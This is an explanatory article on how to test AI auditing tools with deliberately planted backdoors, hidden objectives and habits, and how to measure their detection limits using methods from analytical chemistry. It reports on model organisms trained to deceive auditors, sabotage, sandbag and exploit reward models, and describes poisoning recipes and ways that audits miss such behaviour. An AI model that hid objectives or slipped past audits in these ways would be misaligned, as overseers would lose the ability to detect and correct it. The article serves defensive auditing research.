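# Testing AI auditing tools with planted signals of graded strength, and measuring their detection limits

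## Planted signals and the tools they test

Alignment auditing is the practice of examining an AI model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about. Most of the models audited are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. Such a network contains millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from reading the weights how the model will behave in an untested situation, so auditors use tools. Some tools ask the model questions, some search its weights, and some examine its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. To test whether a tool works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

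Ordinary models have no answer key for checking a tool's findings. If a tool examines a commercial chatbot and reports nothing, the chatbot may have no hidden behaviour or the tool may have missed it. A positive report can be just as hard to check. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged models, gives the simple example of a network that keeps getting one category of input wrong, which may contain deliberate sabotage or may just be badly trained.

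Deception detectors are even harder to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. The label depends on what the model believes and intends, which nobody can observe directly. A model that makes a false statement may be playing a character the prompt suggested, or the prompt may have changed what the model treats as true. The model may also be reacting to a cue with no further aim, as an opossum does when it plays dead.

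A planted signal is a behaviour, backdoor or objective that researchers put into a model on purpose, so that they know the right answer of the audit in advance. A model that carries one is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for other species. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses the term for language models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to show specific behaviours (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data). A proper test also includes clean models, which have no planted signal, to expose tools that find every planted signal only because they flag every model. The TrojAI teams built 19,264 models for their tests, about half of them clean.

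Smith and colleagues think model organisms are promising but doubt that they solve the labelling problem. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably executing a trained response, and its training does not show that it is trying to make Alice believe anything. This matters much more for a tool meant to detect deceptive intent than for one meant to discover that Alice gets wrong answers.

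### What researchers plant

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used one backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger string and another that makes it switch from English to German. To plant the first, they took the opening of an ordinary document (up to 1,000 characters) and added the trigger, followed by several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). Reese and colleagues, who call backdoors trojans, note that readers are more likely to notice a trigger made of random words, while a common phrase goes unnoticed but may also set off the behaviour by accident. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, study models in which the trigger is a type of task,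 such as writing a short verse, instead of a phrase, and the model responds with content that an attacker chose.

A conditional habit or preference appears in an everyday context instead of in response to a secret string. One model in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) favours Italian dishes whenever the conversation turns to food. The paper uses the word "trigger" for this kind of context too. Anyone who asks for a dinner idea can set off the habit, but a single suggestion of risotto is unremarkable, so the habit shows only across many answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes other models of this kind, whose answers depend on a hidden belief that the user is female, or male in a sister version, and which deny this when asked.

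A hidden objective is a planted behaviour that serves some end across many kinds of conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, includes one that steers conversations to make the user emotionally attached and does not admit to it. Experimenters can add concealment separately or leave it out. The eight models in *Telling FIBS* (2026) were trained both to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it, whereas *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to sabotage the AI company Anthropic but not trained to hide it. The line between a habit and an objective is loose, because "objective" is the experimenter's description of what the training data had in common. The doubt about Alice applies here as well.

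### How the behaviour gets in

The more direct way, called transcript distillation, is to train the model on demonstrations. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues prompted another language model to play an assistant with that behaviour, collected 3,000 conversations that showed it clearly, and trained the target model to reproduce the assistant's side. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

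Backdoors in text classifiers work on the same principle, but with shorter examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, in which the attacker picks some training examples at random, inserts the trigger into each, and changes the correct label to the one they want. The classifier then learns to associate the trigger with that label.

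The other way is to train on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, in which the evaluators observe the behaviour. They then gave the model a standing instruction that it is PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour, and it acted as the documents describe. Szablewski and colleagues wrote news articles, advertisements and résumés that convey the behaviour indirectly.

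Models from either route may confess when an auditor asks, which would make them a poor test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added more training. An automated pipeline searched for prompts that drew out a confession, another model rewrote the answers to remove the confession, and the target model then trained on the rewritten answers.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

In black-box questioning, the auditor sends the model text and draws conclusions from its replies, without access to its internals. The auditor can also use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Another technique is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which may bring out material that its training taught it to withhold as an assistant.

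An auditing agent is a language model instructed to investigate another model. It chooses prompts, follows up on odd replies and reports what it finds. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built ends each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another model checks whether any of them is right. Petri, an open-source agent from Anthropic, takes written seed instructions, simulates conversations and settings around them, and returns the transcripts it ranks as most interesting. Developers also test the agents themselves on planted behaviours, as in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Agents can also be used to evaluate other tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that in an auditing game, researchers give an agent a tool and measure how much it improves the agent's ability to uncover the hidden behaviour.

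Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected effect to the input that would cause it. The method needs the model's weights, some clean inputs and a target label $y^*$ that an attacker might have chosen. In the form that Yan and colleagues give, it looks for the text $t$ that minimises

$$L(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(M(x \oplus t),\, y^{*}\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ ranges over clean inputs whose correct label is not $y^*$, $x \oplus t$ is the input with the candidate trigger attached, and the cross-entropy is small when the model $M$ assigns high probability to $y^*$. Because words are discrete and the search requires continuous values, it runs over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The auditor repeats the search for each possible target label. Each search returns a candidate trigger, its loss $L$, and the share of inputs that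 the trigger flips to $y^*$. A low loss and a high share suggest a backdoor.

A classifier over model weights takes summary statistics of each layer's weights (minimum, maximum, mean, median, spread) and returns a probability that the model carries a plant, without running the model on any text. Training the classifier requires a set of clean and backdoored models; Yan and colleagues used 100, half of them backdoored. Once trained, it can check a new model quickly, but its output doesn't indicate what the trigger or the behaviour might be.

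Most of the remaining tools work on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces at every token. A linear probe turns one such list into a single score by multiplying each number by a coefficient and adding up the results. The coefficients are learned from labelled examples, such as honest answers and lies, and the probe can score only the distinction those labels mark.

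An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a question beforehand. The autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable themes. The auditor gets a list of the features active at each token, with short descriptions. The list can be very long. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general prompts, took the top 50 features at every position, and then had to filter out positions where the features had no common theme.

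The logit lens is simpler. A language model's last step converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer and gives the auditor a list of the highest-scoring tokens. Szablewski and colleagues have a model that brings up submarines in any military context. An auditor applying the logit lens to this model would hope to see submarine-related tokens on the list even when the prompt is about something else.

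Activation oracles are language models that take another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answer in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them in *Activation Oracles*. In their opening example, a suspect model plays a guessing game and gives hints for a secret word, "tree", without writing it. The auditor gives the model's activations to the oracle and asks for the word, and the oracle names it. Correct answers need careful interpretation, because *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone.

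Model diffing compares the suspect model with a reference model, usually the one from which its fine-tuning started. The auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's, which removes whatever the two models share, and pass the difference to the logit lens or an oracle. Other versions are text-based. Sun and colleagues run both models on the same passages from 141 tasks and pick the three tasks where the models' next-token predictions differ most. They then search for phrases that recur in the suspect model's responses on those three tasks but never occur in the reference model's. Model diffing requires a suitable reference model, which a developer will normally have but an outside auditor may not.

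### Scores, thresholds and rates

To turn such outputs into a verdict, researchers compute a detector score, and the tool flags a model when the score reaches a threshold. In the method of Sun and colleagues, the score for a task is the largest share of the suspect model's responses that contain any one new phrase, and the threshold is 0.60. If 70 of 100 responses to verse-writing prompts contained the same new brand name, the score would be 0.70 and the tool would flag the model. An agent or an oracle answers in words, so researchers have to construct a score, such as the share of repeated investigations in which it names the planted behaviour.

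Here is an invented test on 40 model organisms and 40 clean models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Clean | 2 | 38 | 40 |

The true positive rate is the share of planted models that the tool flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags, here 2 out of 40, or 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a true positive rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

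The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the planted signal. Sun and colleagues added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, which gives rates of 1.0%, 2.9% and 4.8%. The same number of poisoned examples can give very different rates when training sets differ in size. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

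The expression rate is the share of the finished model's responses that show the planted behaviour on prompts meant to elicit it. Researchers call this the attack success rate when the plant is a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger in the prompt, because a model that always shows the behaviour would otherwise look like one that shows it only when triggered. Souly and colleagues add a check with strings that are similar to the trigger but not identical.

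The invented table treats its 40 planted models as interchangeable. Suppose the 30 flagged models show their behaviour in nine out of ten responses, and the 10 missed ones in one out of ten. Then the 75% figure reflects the mix of models the experimenter happened to build as much as it reflects the tool, and a different mix could have produced almost any other figure. The weakest signal the tool can find at a given false positive rate is a more useful measure. Analytical chemists call the equivalent measure for their assays a limit of detection.

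## What a single pass-fail planted test can and cannot show

A detection curve gives the probability that a tool finds a planted signal at each strength the signal might have. If $S$ is the delivered strength, meaning the strength that the model actually took up in training, the curve is

$$D(s) = \Pr(\text{the tool flags the model} \mid S = s)$$

A pass-fail test on one planted model is a single trial at one signal strength $s$. Repeating it on more models with the same $s$ gives a better estimate of the detection rate at that strength, but very little information about where the detection curve starts to rise or how steeply.

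Engineers have long drawn the same curve for tools that look for cracks in metal parts without damaging them, a practice called nondestructive evaluation (NDE). *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) defines the curve as the probability of an alarm given the size of the crack. The curve can be above zero even where there is no crack. In an AI audit, its height at zero signal strength is the false positive rate on clean models.

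A simple calculation shows why the curve rises. Suppose an auditor asks a model 20 relevant questions, and each answer independently shows the planted behaviour with probability $s$, the expression rate. The auditor sees the behaviour at least once with probability $1-(1-s)^{20}$, which is 33% at an expression rate of 2%, 64% at 5% and 99% at 20%. But one instance may not be enough, as with the model that favours Italian food. An auditor who needs three instances to notice a pattern succeeds 8% of the time at an expression rate of 5%, and 79% at 20%. A test at an expression rate of 50% would not separate an auditor who needs one instance from one who needs three, because both would succeed almost every time.

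### Two tools whose curves cross

In this invented example, two tools each have a 5% false positive rate, and researchers run both on many planted models at each of five expression rates.

| Expression rate | Tool A finds | Tool B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 10% | 30% | 55% |
| 20% | 95% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% |

A researcher who tests only at 50% will rank tool A first, while one who tests only at 5% will rank tool B first by a wide margin. Both measurements are correct, but neither ranking holds at every strength. On the weakest plants, at 2%, tool A flags planted models no more often than clean ones, and it improves abruptly between 10% and 20%. Tool B improves slowly as the signal gets stronger and still misses one in ten of the strongest plants.

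Even limits of detection can rank the tools differently, depending on the detection probability the researcher chooses. If we interpolate linearly between the rows, tool B finds half of the plants at an expression rate of about 9%, and tool A does so at about 13%. But tool A finds 95% of them at a rate of 20%, and tool B doesn't reach 95% at any strength in the table.

All of this assumes many models per row. With one model at 5%, both tools will probably miss it (probability 0.90 × 0.65, or about 59%), and the researcher will learn nothing about which is better.

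The choice between the tools depends on the signal strengths an auditor expects to meet. If 80% of real cases had an expression rate of 5% and the rest had a rate of 50%, tool A would find 28% of them and tool B 46%. If the proportions were reversed, tool A would find slightly more than tool B, 82% compared with 79%. Nobody knows the real proportions for hidden behaviour in AI models, but with a full curve an auditor can at least compare the tools under several assumptions.

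Detection curves also cross in real data. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural network that looks for cracks in photographs with earlier estimates of how well human inspectors find them. With one of these estimates, the fitted equations give the network an 81% chance of finding a 50 mm crack and the inspectors 62%. The curves cross at about 150 mm, and at 300 mm the network has a 95% chance and the inspectors over 99%. The paper also simulates populations of cracks. When the average crack is 37 mm long and lengths vary widely, the network misses 20% of the total crack length and the inspectors miss 34%. When the average is 372 mm, the network misses 3.7% and the inspectors 1.7%.

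The crossing is less certain than the network's advantage on short cracks, because the data behind the inspectors' curve stop at about 137 mm. The network also raised false alarms in 20% of the images, and a fair ranking would hold the inspectors to the same rate. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) sets three methods of reading heat images of metal parts to the same 3% false alarm rate, then compares the crack size that each finds 90% of the time, which are 52.2, 53.8 and 61.0 thousandths of an inch. The best of these methods is ahead at almost every crack size, so a single number is a reasonable summary there, but it wouldn't be for tools A and B.

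The same paper repeats a saying among inspectors that what matters is "the largest flaw we might miss". By that standard tool A is better, because it finds every plant at 50%. The standard is probably better suited to cracks than to AI models, where a behaviour that appears in 2% of responses can still do serious harm.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known planted test in alignment auditing is the blind game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to exploit errors in that grading even when users would not want it to.

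*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe and adapts it to rebuild the model on openly available weights. The model first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide why it did so. The model also exploited the five biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned something broader than the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

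Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had neither and could only send the model text and read its replies. The first three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts that took the model out of its assistant role. The fourth team did not find it.

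Three out of four is 75%, but four trials are compatible with a very wide range of underlying success rates. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, gives that range without relying on a large-sample approximation. Its lower end is the success rate $p_L$ at which three or more successes in four would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

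$$4p_L^3(1-p_L) + p_L^4 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L \approx 0.19$$

$$1 - p_U^4 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U \approx 0.99$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 19% to 99%. In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest(3, 4).proportion_ci(0.95, "exact")` returns the same answer.

The more familiar formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give 33% to 117%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the problem goes beyond such impossible intervals. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian one. For three out of four,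 the Wilson interval is about 30% to 95% and the Bayesian one about 28% to 95%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

Even a perfect score would have left the tool's true detection rate uncertain. Four out of four gives a confidence interval of 40% to 100%, and one out of one gives 2.5% to 100%. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* reports that aircraft engineers conventionally ask for 90% detection of a critical crack size with 95% confidence, and that these two figures were chosen on an arbitrary basis. A tool with no misses would need 29 successes in a row at one size to meet that target, since a tool with a true rate of 90% would do this less than 5% of the time.

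The interval of 19% to 99% also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the teams as four independent tries under the same conditions. The only team that failed was the only one with restricted access. The restriction may well be why it failed, but if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be this one. More importantly, all four teams examined one model at one strength, so a hundred more teams would have given a precise success rate for that model but no evidence about a weaker version of it.

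Human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic also says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough human experts for meaningful statistics. Its investigator agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many parallel runs. The detection rate for the same planted signal therefore varies considerably with how much searching counts as one try. These rates, too, were measured at a single signal strength.

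The replication shows how far results can shift when the model changes but the recipe stays roughly the same. Marks and colleagues had found that asking the model to write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and that having it continue a third-person description of an assistant did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times on the rebuilt model and got rates near zero. A technique with a true rate of 1.2% would reveal nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so the drop from 1.2% could be chance, but the drop from 11.4% is almost certainly real.

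### How one test overstates or understates a tool

Researchers want a plant that works, so they tend to make it strong. If natural cases had an expression rate of 5% and the experimenter planted at 50%, tool A would score perfectly on the test but succeed only 10% of the time in use. Anthropic warns of a related problem in its own tests, where implanted behaviours may not be representative of those in real models.

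Planting can also leave side traces that a tool picks up without detecting the behaviour itself. In the bridge photographs, for example, Kompanets and colleagues knew the length of each crack because an inspector had marked it on the steel, so the network could have learned to look for the marks. The sample also leaves out cracks that people overlook, because inspectors had already found every crack in it.

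Telling the auditor too much can also make a tool look better than it is. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tell their agent that a behaviour was planted, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. They also allow the agent ten guesses, which leaves room to list common faults such as flattery. Developing a tool on the same model that is later used to test it has a similar effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it did this with the Marks game, though it took steps to limit the effect.

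A miss can be just as misleading, because the model may not have learned the planted behaviour. In the replication, a version trained only by imitating high-scoring answers generalised less well to the held-out biases, so an auditor who found no broad objective in it might have been right. The model may also have learned the behaviour but express it too rarely for a useful comparison. At a 2% expression rate, both invented tools miss at least 80% of plants, though both do well at a 20% rate. An overly strict threshold can also make a working tool fail the test.

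Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because a tool usually needs a lot of work before an agent can use it. In AuditBench, an agent that could have the target model continue raw text succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with ordinary chat. Success rose to 58% when Sheshadri and colleagues had a second model generate varied prompts for the same technique. Testing only the first version would have suggested that the technique didn't help, though it became the best in the collection.

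Treutlein and colleagues found a different weakness in their audit of three saboteur models and two benign ones. Working alone, the automated agent caught only the most blatant saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when it averaged scores and wrote summaries over roughly 2,100 transcripts. A human who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly. Someone who saw only the agent's overall verdict might have concluded that its questions were too weak, when the problem was in the summarising.

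### When one planted test is enough

A single test can show that detection is possible, but the strength of the evidence depends on how easily the tool could have succeeded by luck. A team is unlikely to guess that a model has a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, so even one successful team in the Marks game would have been good evidence that an audit can uncover such an objective. A yes-or-no flag on one model, with no clean models for comparison, is much weaker evidence. Coin flips would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five of Treutlein and colleagues' models correctly.

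Single tests also need few resources. The human auditor in that experiment had two hours, and the experiment tested only whether the company's usual audit would catch an undisguised saboteur. For a basic case like this, a test at one strength is a sensible place to start, and a failure would have been alarming whatever the results at other strengths. If a tool repeatedly misses blatant plants that were confirmed to have been implanted successfully, there is little reason to run a graded series, because a weaker plant will rarely be easier to find. A few misses are not enough to establish this, though, since five misses out of five are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 52%.

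The most routine use of a single pass-fail test is to catch a broken pipeline, such as a tool that loads the wrong weights or a grader that rejects correct answers. A strong plant is best for this, because a working tool should almost never miss it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of models that conceal a capability during a test. Before the main experiment, they ran a trial game with two simple sandbagging models and three benign ones, mainly to check the handover between teams and look for information leaks. The trial took up to 40 person-hours of the auditors' time, compared with 240 for the main game.

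The trial would have been a poor guide to the auditors' sensitivity. Reading transcripts and varying prompts mostly worked on the simple models, although the team missed one sandbagger. On the harder models of the main game, the same team had more methods and more time, but it classified one of five correctly in the first phase and two of five after it gained permission to retrain the models. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from either game because ten models and one team are too few.

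## How analytical chemistry defines a detection limit

When chemists look for very small amounts of a substance, even a blank, which is a sample containing none of it, gives a reading. Electrical noise, contamination and other substances in the sample all contribute to this reading, which changes from one measurement to the next, so a low reading may come from a trace of the substance or from a blank. Chemists therefore set two limits: the reading above which they report a detection, and the smallest amount of the substance that will reliably produce such a reading.

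Analytical chemists call the substance being measured the analyte and the measuring procedure an assay. *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues, 2012) gives medical laboratories guidance on both limits. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes this guideline, usually known as EP17, and the US Food and Drug Administration recognises it for regulatory purposes. *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation* (Armbruster and Pry, 2008) explains the formulas from EP17's 2004 edition.

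### The two formulas

Suppose a laboratory measures a blank many times and gets an average reading of 3.20 units, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely the readings spread around their average) of 3.40. The limit of blank is

$$\text{LoB} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{blank}} = 3.20 + 1.645 \times 3.40 \approx 8.8$$

The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that random errors often follow. On this curve, 95% of values lie below the point 1.645 SDs above the average. The more familiar 1.96 leaves out 2.5% at each end, but only the upper end matters here because an unusually low reading from a blank never causes a false alarm. A laboratory that reports a detection whenever a reading exceeds 8.8 will raise a false alarm on 5% of blanks.

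It is tempting to call 8.8 the detection limit. But consider a sample with just enough analyte to give an average reading of 8.8. A bell curve is symmetrical, so half of the sample's readings fall below 8.8, and the laboratory misses it half the time. To miss it only 5% of the time, the laboratory needs a sample whose average reading is another 1.645 SDs higher. The relevant SD is now that of a sample with a little analyte in it, which may differ from the blank's. If it is 3.11, the limit of detection is

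$$\text{LoD} = \text{LoB} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{low sample}} = 8.8 + 1.645 \times 3.11 \approx 13.9$$

If the SD is 3.11 for every sample that contains some analyte, the same arithmetic gives the detection rate at other levels:

| Average reading of the sample | Share of readings above 8.8 |
|---|---|
| 3.2 (blank) | 5% |
| 6.0 | 18% |
| 8.8 | 50% |
| 11.0 | 76% |
| 13.9 | 95% |
| 16.0 | 99% |

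This is a detection curve, with the average reading in place of delivered strength. LoD50 is 8.8, the same as the limit of blank, and LoD95 is 13.9. A single reading of 10 counts as a detection even though it is below 13.9, because the laboratory compares each reading with the limit of blank. The limit of detection is a property of the assay, and laboratories use it to predict which samples the assay will detect.

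### Currie's distinction

Before 1968, chemists used the term "detection limit" for several different quantities. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how Lloyd Currie, a chemist at NIST's predecessor, demonstrated the problem in a paper of the same name. Currie applied eight common definitions to one simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source by a detector with 10% efficiency and a background of 20 counts per minute. The resulting detection limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

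Currie separated the decision to report a detection from the method's capability to detect. The critical level is the signal above which a chemist reports a detection, and the detection limit is the true amount that can be expected to produce one. Earlier attempts include a 1963 paper on radiation counters by Bernard Altshuler and Bernard Pasternack, mentioned by AIHA (2017), a US association for workplace health. But Currie's version became, according to *Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (2019), "the internationally accepted scientific basis".

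Currie first subtracts the average blank, which simplifies the formulas. If the SD is $\sigma_0$ at every level, the critical level is $1.645\,\sigma_0$ and the detection limit is $3.29\,\sigma_0$. With the blank SD of 3.40 from the example, these are 5.6 and 11.2 above the blank average, or readings of 8.8 and 14.4. The earlier answer of 13.9 is a little lower only because the low sample had a smaller SD. The multipliers rise to 2.33 and 4.65 if the chemist subtracts a single fresh blank from each sample instead of a well-established average, because that blank has its own random error.

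Laboratories once commonly used three SDs above the blank as both the threshold for declaring a detection and the detection limit. Currie (1995) explains in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, a set of recommendations for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, that this gives a false alarm on about 0.15% of blanks but misses half the samples at the supposed limit. Armbruster and Pry describe a similar shortcut, in which the laboratory measures only blanks and adds two SDs to their mean. They quote an earlier complaint that such a limit "defines only the ability to measure nothing". The complaint would also apply to an auditing tool whose developers had tested it on clean models but never on models with weak planted signals.

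Chemists still disagree about whether a detection limit must control misses as well as false alarms, according to *Statistics in Analytical Chemistry*, a column in the magazine *American Laboratory*. An earlier instalment recommends that chemists drop detection limits altogether and report every measurement. This is reasonable advice for reporting a result, and Currie also tells laboratories to report the estimate and its uncertainty even when the verdict is "not detected". But it doesn't help someone choose an assay before measuring anything, and Currie considers this kind of planning the most important use of a detection limit.

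### Few blanks and lopsided readings

The formulas need a good estimate of the SD, and a handful of blanks is too few to give one. With five blanks, Currie replaces the multiplier 1.645 with 2.132 to keep false alarms at 5%. The detection limit would be 3.29 times the SD if the SD were known exactly, but with five blanks it could plausibly be as high as 9.65 times the observed SD. It takes about 50 blanks to bring the uncertainty in the SD down to 10%.

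Armbruster and Pry recommend that a manufacturer use 60 replicates (repeat measurements) to establish a limit of blank or a limit of detection, spread over at least two instruments and two batches of reagents. A laboratory that only wants to check the manufacturer's claim can use 20. It measures a sample at the claimed limit of detection and accepts the claim if no more than 5% of the readings, or one in 20, fall below the limit of blank. This check is rough. If the assay detects the sample exactly 95% of the time, as claimed, the claim will still fail about 26% of the time. If the assay detects it only 80% of the time, the claim will pass about 7% of the time.

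More replicates don't help if the readings don't follow a bell curve. Many analysers never report a value below zero, so their blank readings pile up at zero with a few high ones. Suppose 54 of 60 blanks read 0 and the other six read 20. The mean is 2.0 and the SD is 6.05, so the formula gives a limit of blank of about 12. Six of the 60 blanks exceed that limit, so the false alarm rate is 10% instead of the intended 5%.

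When blank readings don't follow a bell curve, the laboratory can use percentiles instead of the formula. It sorts the 60 blank readings and puts the limit of blank between the 57th and the 58th, so that three of them, or 5%, lie above it. In the lopsided example both of those readings are 20, so the limit is 20 and no blank exceeds it. The false alarm rate can't be exactly 5% when readings take only a few values, which is why Currie defines the critical level by a rate "no greater than" the target. For the limit of detection, the laboratory finds the lowest concentration at which 95% of readings exceed the limit of blank. When the readings do follow a bell curve, percentiles use the data less efficiently than the formula does. With 20 blanks, the limit of blank lies between the two highest readings, so one odd blank can move it a long way.

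### Measuring how much is there

Detecting an analyte is easier than measuring it. The limit of quantitation is the lowest concentration at which the assay meets the laboratory's preset targets for bias (systematic error) and imprecision (random error). It can equal the limit of detection but can't be lower.

Currie's default target is an SD of 10% of the true amount. With a constant SD, this puts the limit of quantitation at $10\,\sigma_0$, about three times the detection limit. In the worked example it would be 34 units above the blank average. The gap between the two limits widens if larger amounts give more variable readings. When the SD grows by 0.04 units for each extra unit of signal, the detection limit rises from $3.29\,\sigma_0$ to $3.52\,\sigma_0$, while the limit of quantitation rises from $10\,\sigma_0$ to $16.67\,\sigma_0$.

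The equivalent for an auditing tool would be the lowest expression rate it can estimate to a stated accuracy. A tool may reliably detect that a model has a planted habit without being able to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

### Assays that answer yes or no

Some assays give only a positive or negative result, as do many auditing tools. *Probit Analysis 1* (Westgard and Westgard, 2020) explains how laboratories find the limit of detection for molecular tests such as those for the COVID-19 virus. A blank always reads zero in these tests, so it has no spread to put into a formula. The laboratory instead prepares samples at several concentrations, tests each one many times and records the share of positive results, called the hit rate. The limit of detection is the concentration with a hit rate of 95%.

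Since the laboratory is unlikely to prepare exactly that concentration, it fits a curve to the hit rates it has. The hit rate usually follows an S-shape as the concentration rises. Probit regression turns this into a straight line by converting each hit rate $p$ into $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the number of SDs from the centre of a bell curve below which a share $p$ of the curve lies. A hit rate of 50% becomes 0, and one of 95% becomes 1.645. With $c$ for the concentration, the line and the limit are

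$$\Phi^{-1}(p) = a + b\log_{10} c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{LoD95} = 10^{(1.645-a)/b}$$

Westgard and Westgard reconstruct an example from EP17 in which $b$ is 2.062 and $a$ is −1.647. (They add 5 to every probit, an old convention that avoids negative numbers.) The limit of detection is about 39, close to the 36.5 in the guideline. On the same line, LoD50 is about 6, so an assay that detects half of the samples at one concentration may need six times as much analyte to detect 95%.

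Logistic regression works the same way but uses the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in place of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle and differ mostly at very high and very low hit rates. Researchers can apply either method to AI tools.

The choice of data points can matter more than the choice of curve. In a study of one COVID-19 test, eight laboratories measured seven concentrations of virus with at least 22 replicates each, and reported a limit of 0.005 plaque-forming units per millilitre. Westgard and Westgard fitted a line to the five usable points and got 0.010, but got 0.006 when they left out the lowest point. They consider the laboratories' study a good one, so a factor of two probably understates how much such limits can shift.

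Hit rates of 0% and 100% are of little use for the straight-line fit because the conversion turns them into minus and plus infinity. In a worked example in EP17, only two of the six initial concentrations gave hit rates between 0% and 100%, so the analysts had to add two more. Westgard and Westgard recommend at least four usable concentrations.

The detection limit is also easier to calculate when the blank always reads zero. Currie considered a radiation counter with no background, for which a single count is enough to report a detection. The detection limit is then the amount that produces three counts on average, because the chance of getting no counts when the average is three is $e^{-3}$, or 5%. Much the same reasoning applies to an auditor looking for a behaviour that clean models never show. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor needs an expression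 rate of about 14% with 20 relevant questions, or about 1.5% with 200.

### What carries over to AI models

Much of this procedure applies to auditing tools with little change. Clean models replace the blanks, and planted signals of decreasing strength the dilutions. Currie advises chemists to measure between the blank and the detection limit, where detection is uncertain. For an auditing tool, this means planting signals weak enough that the tool sometimes misses them.

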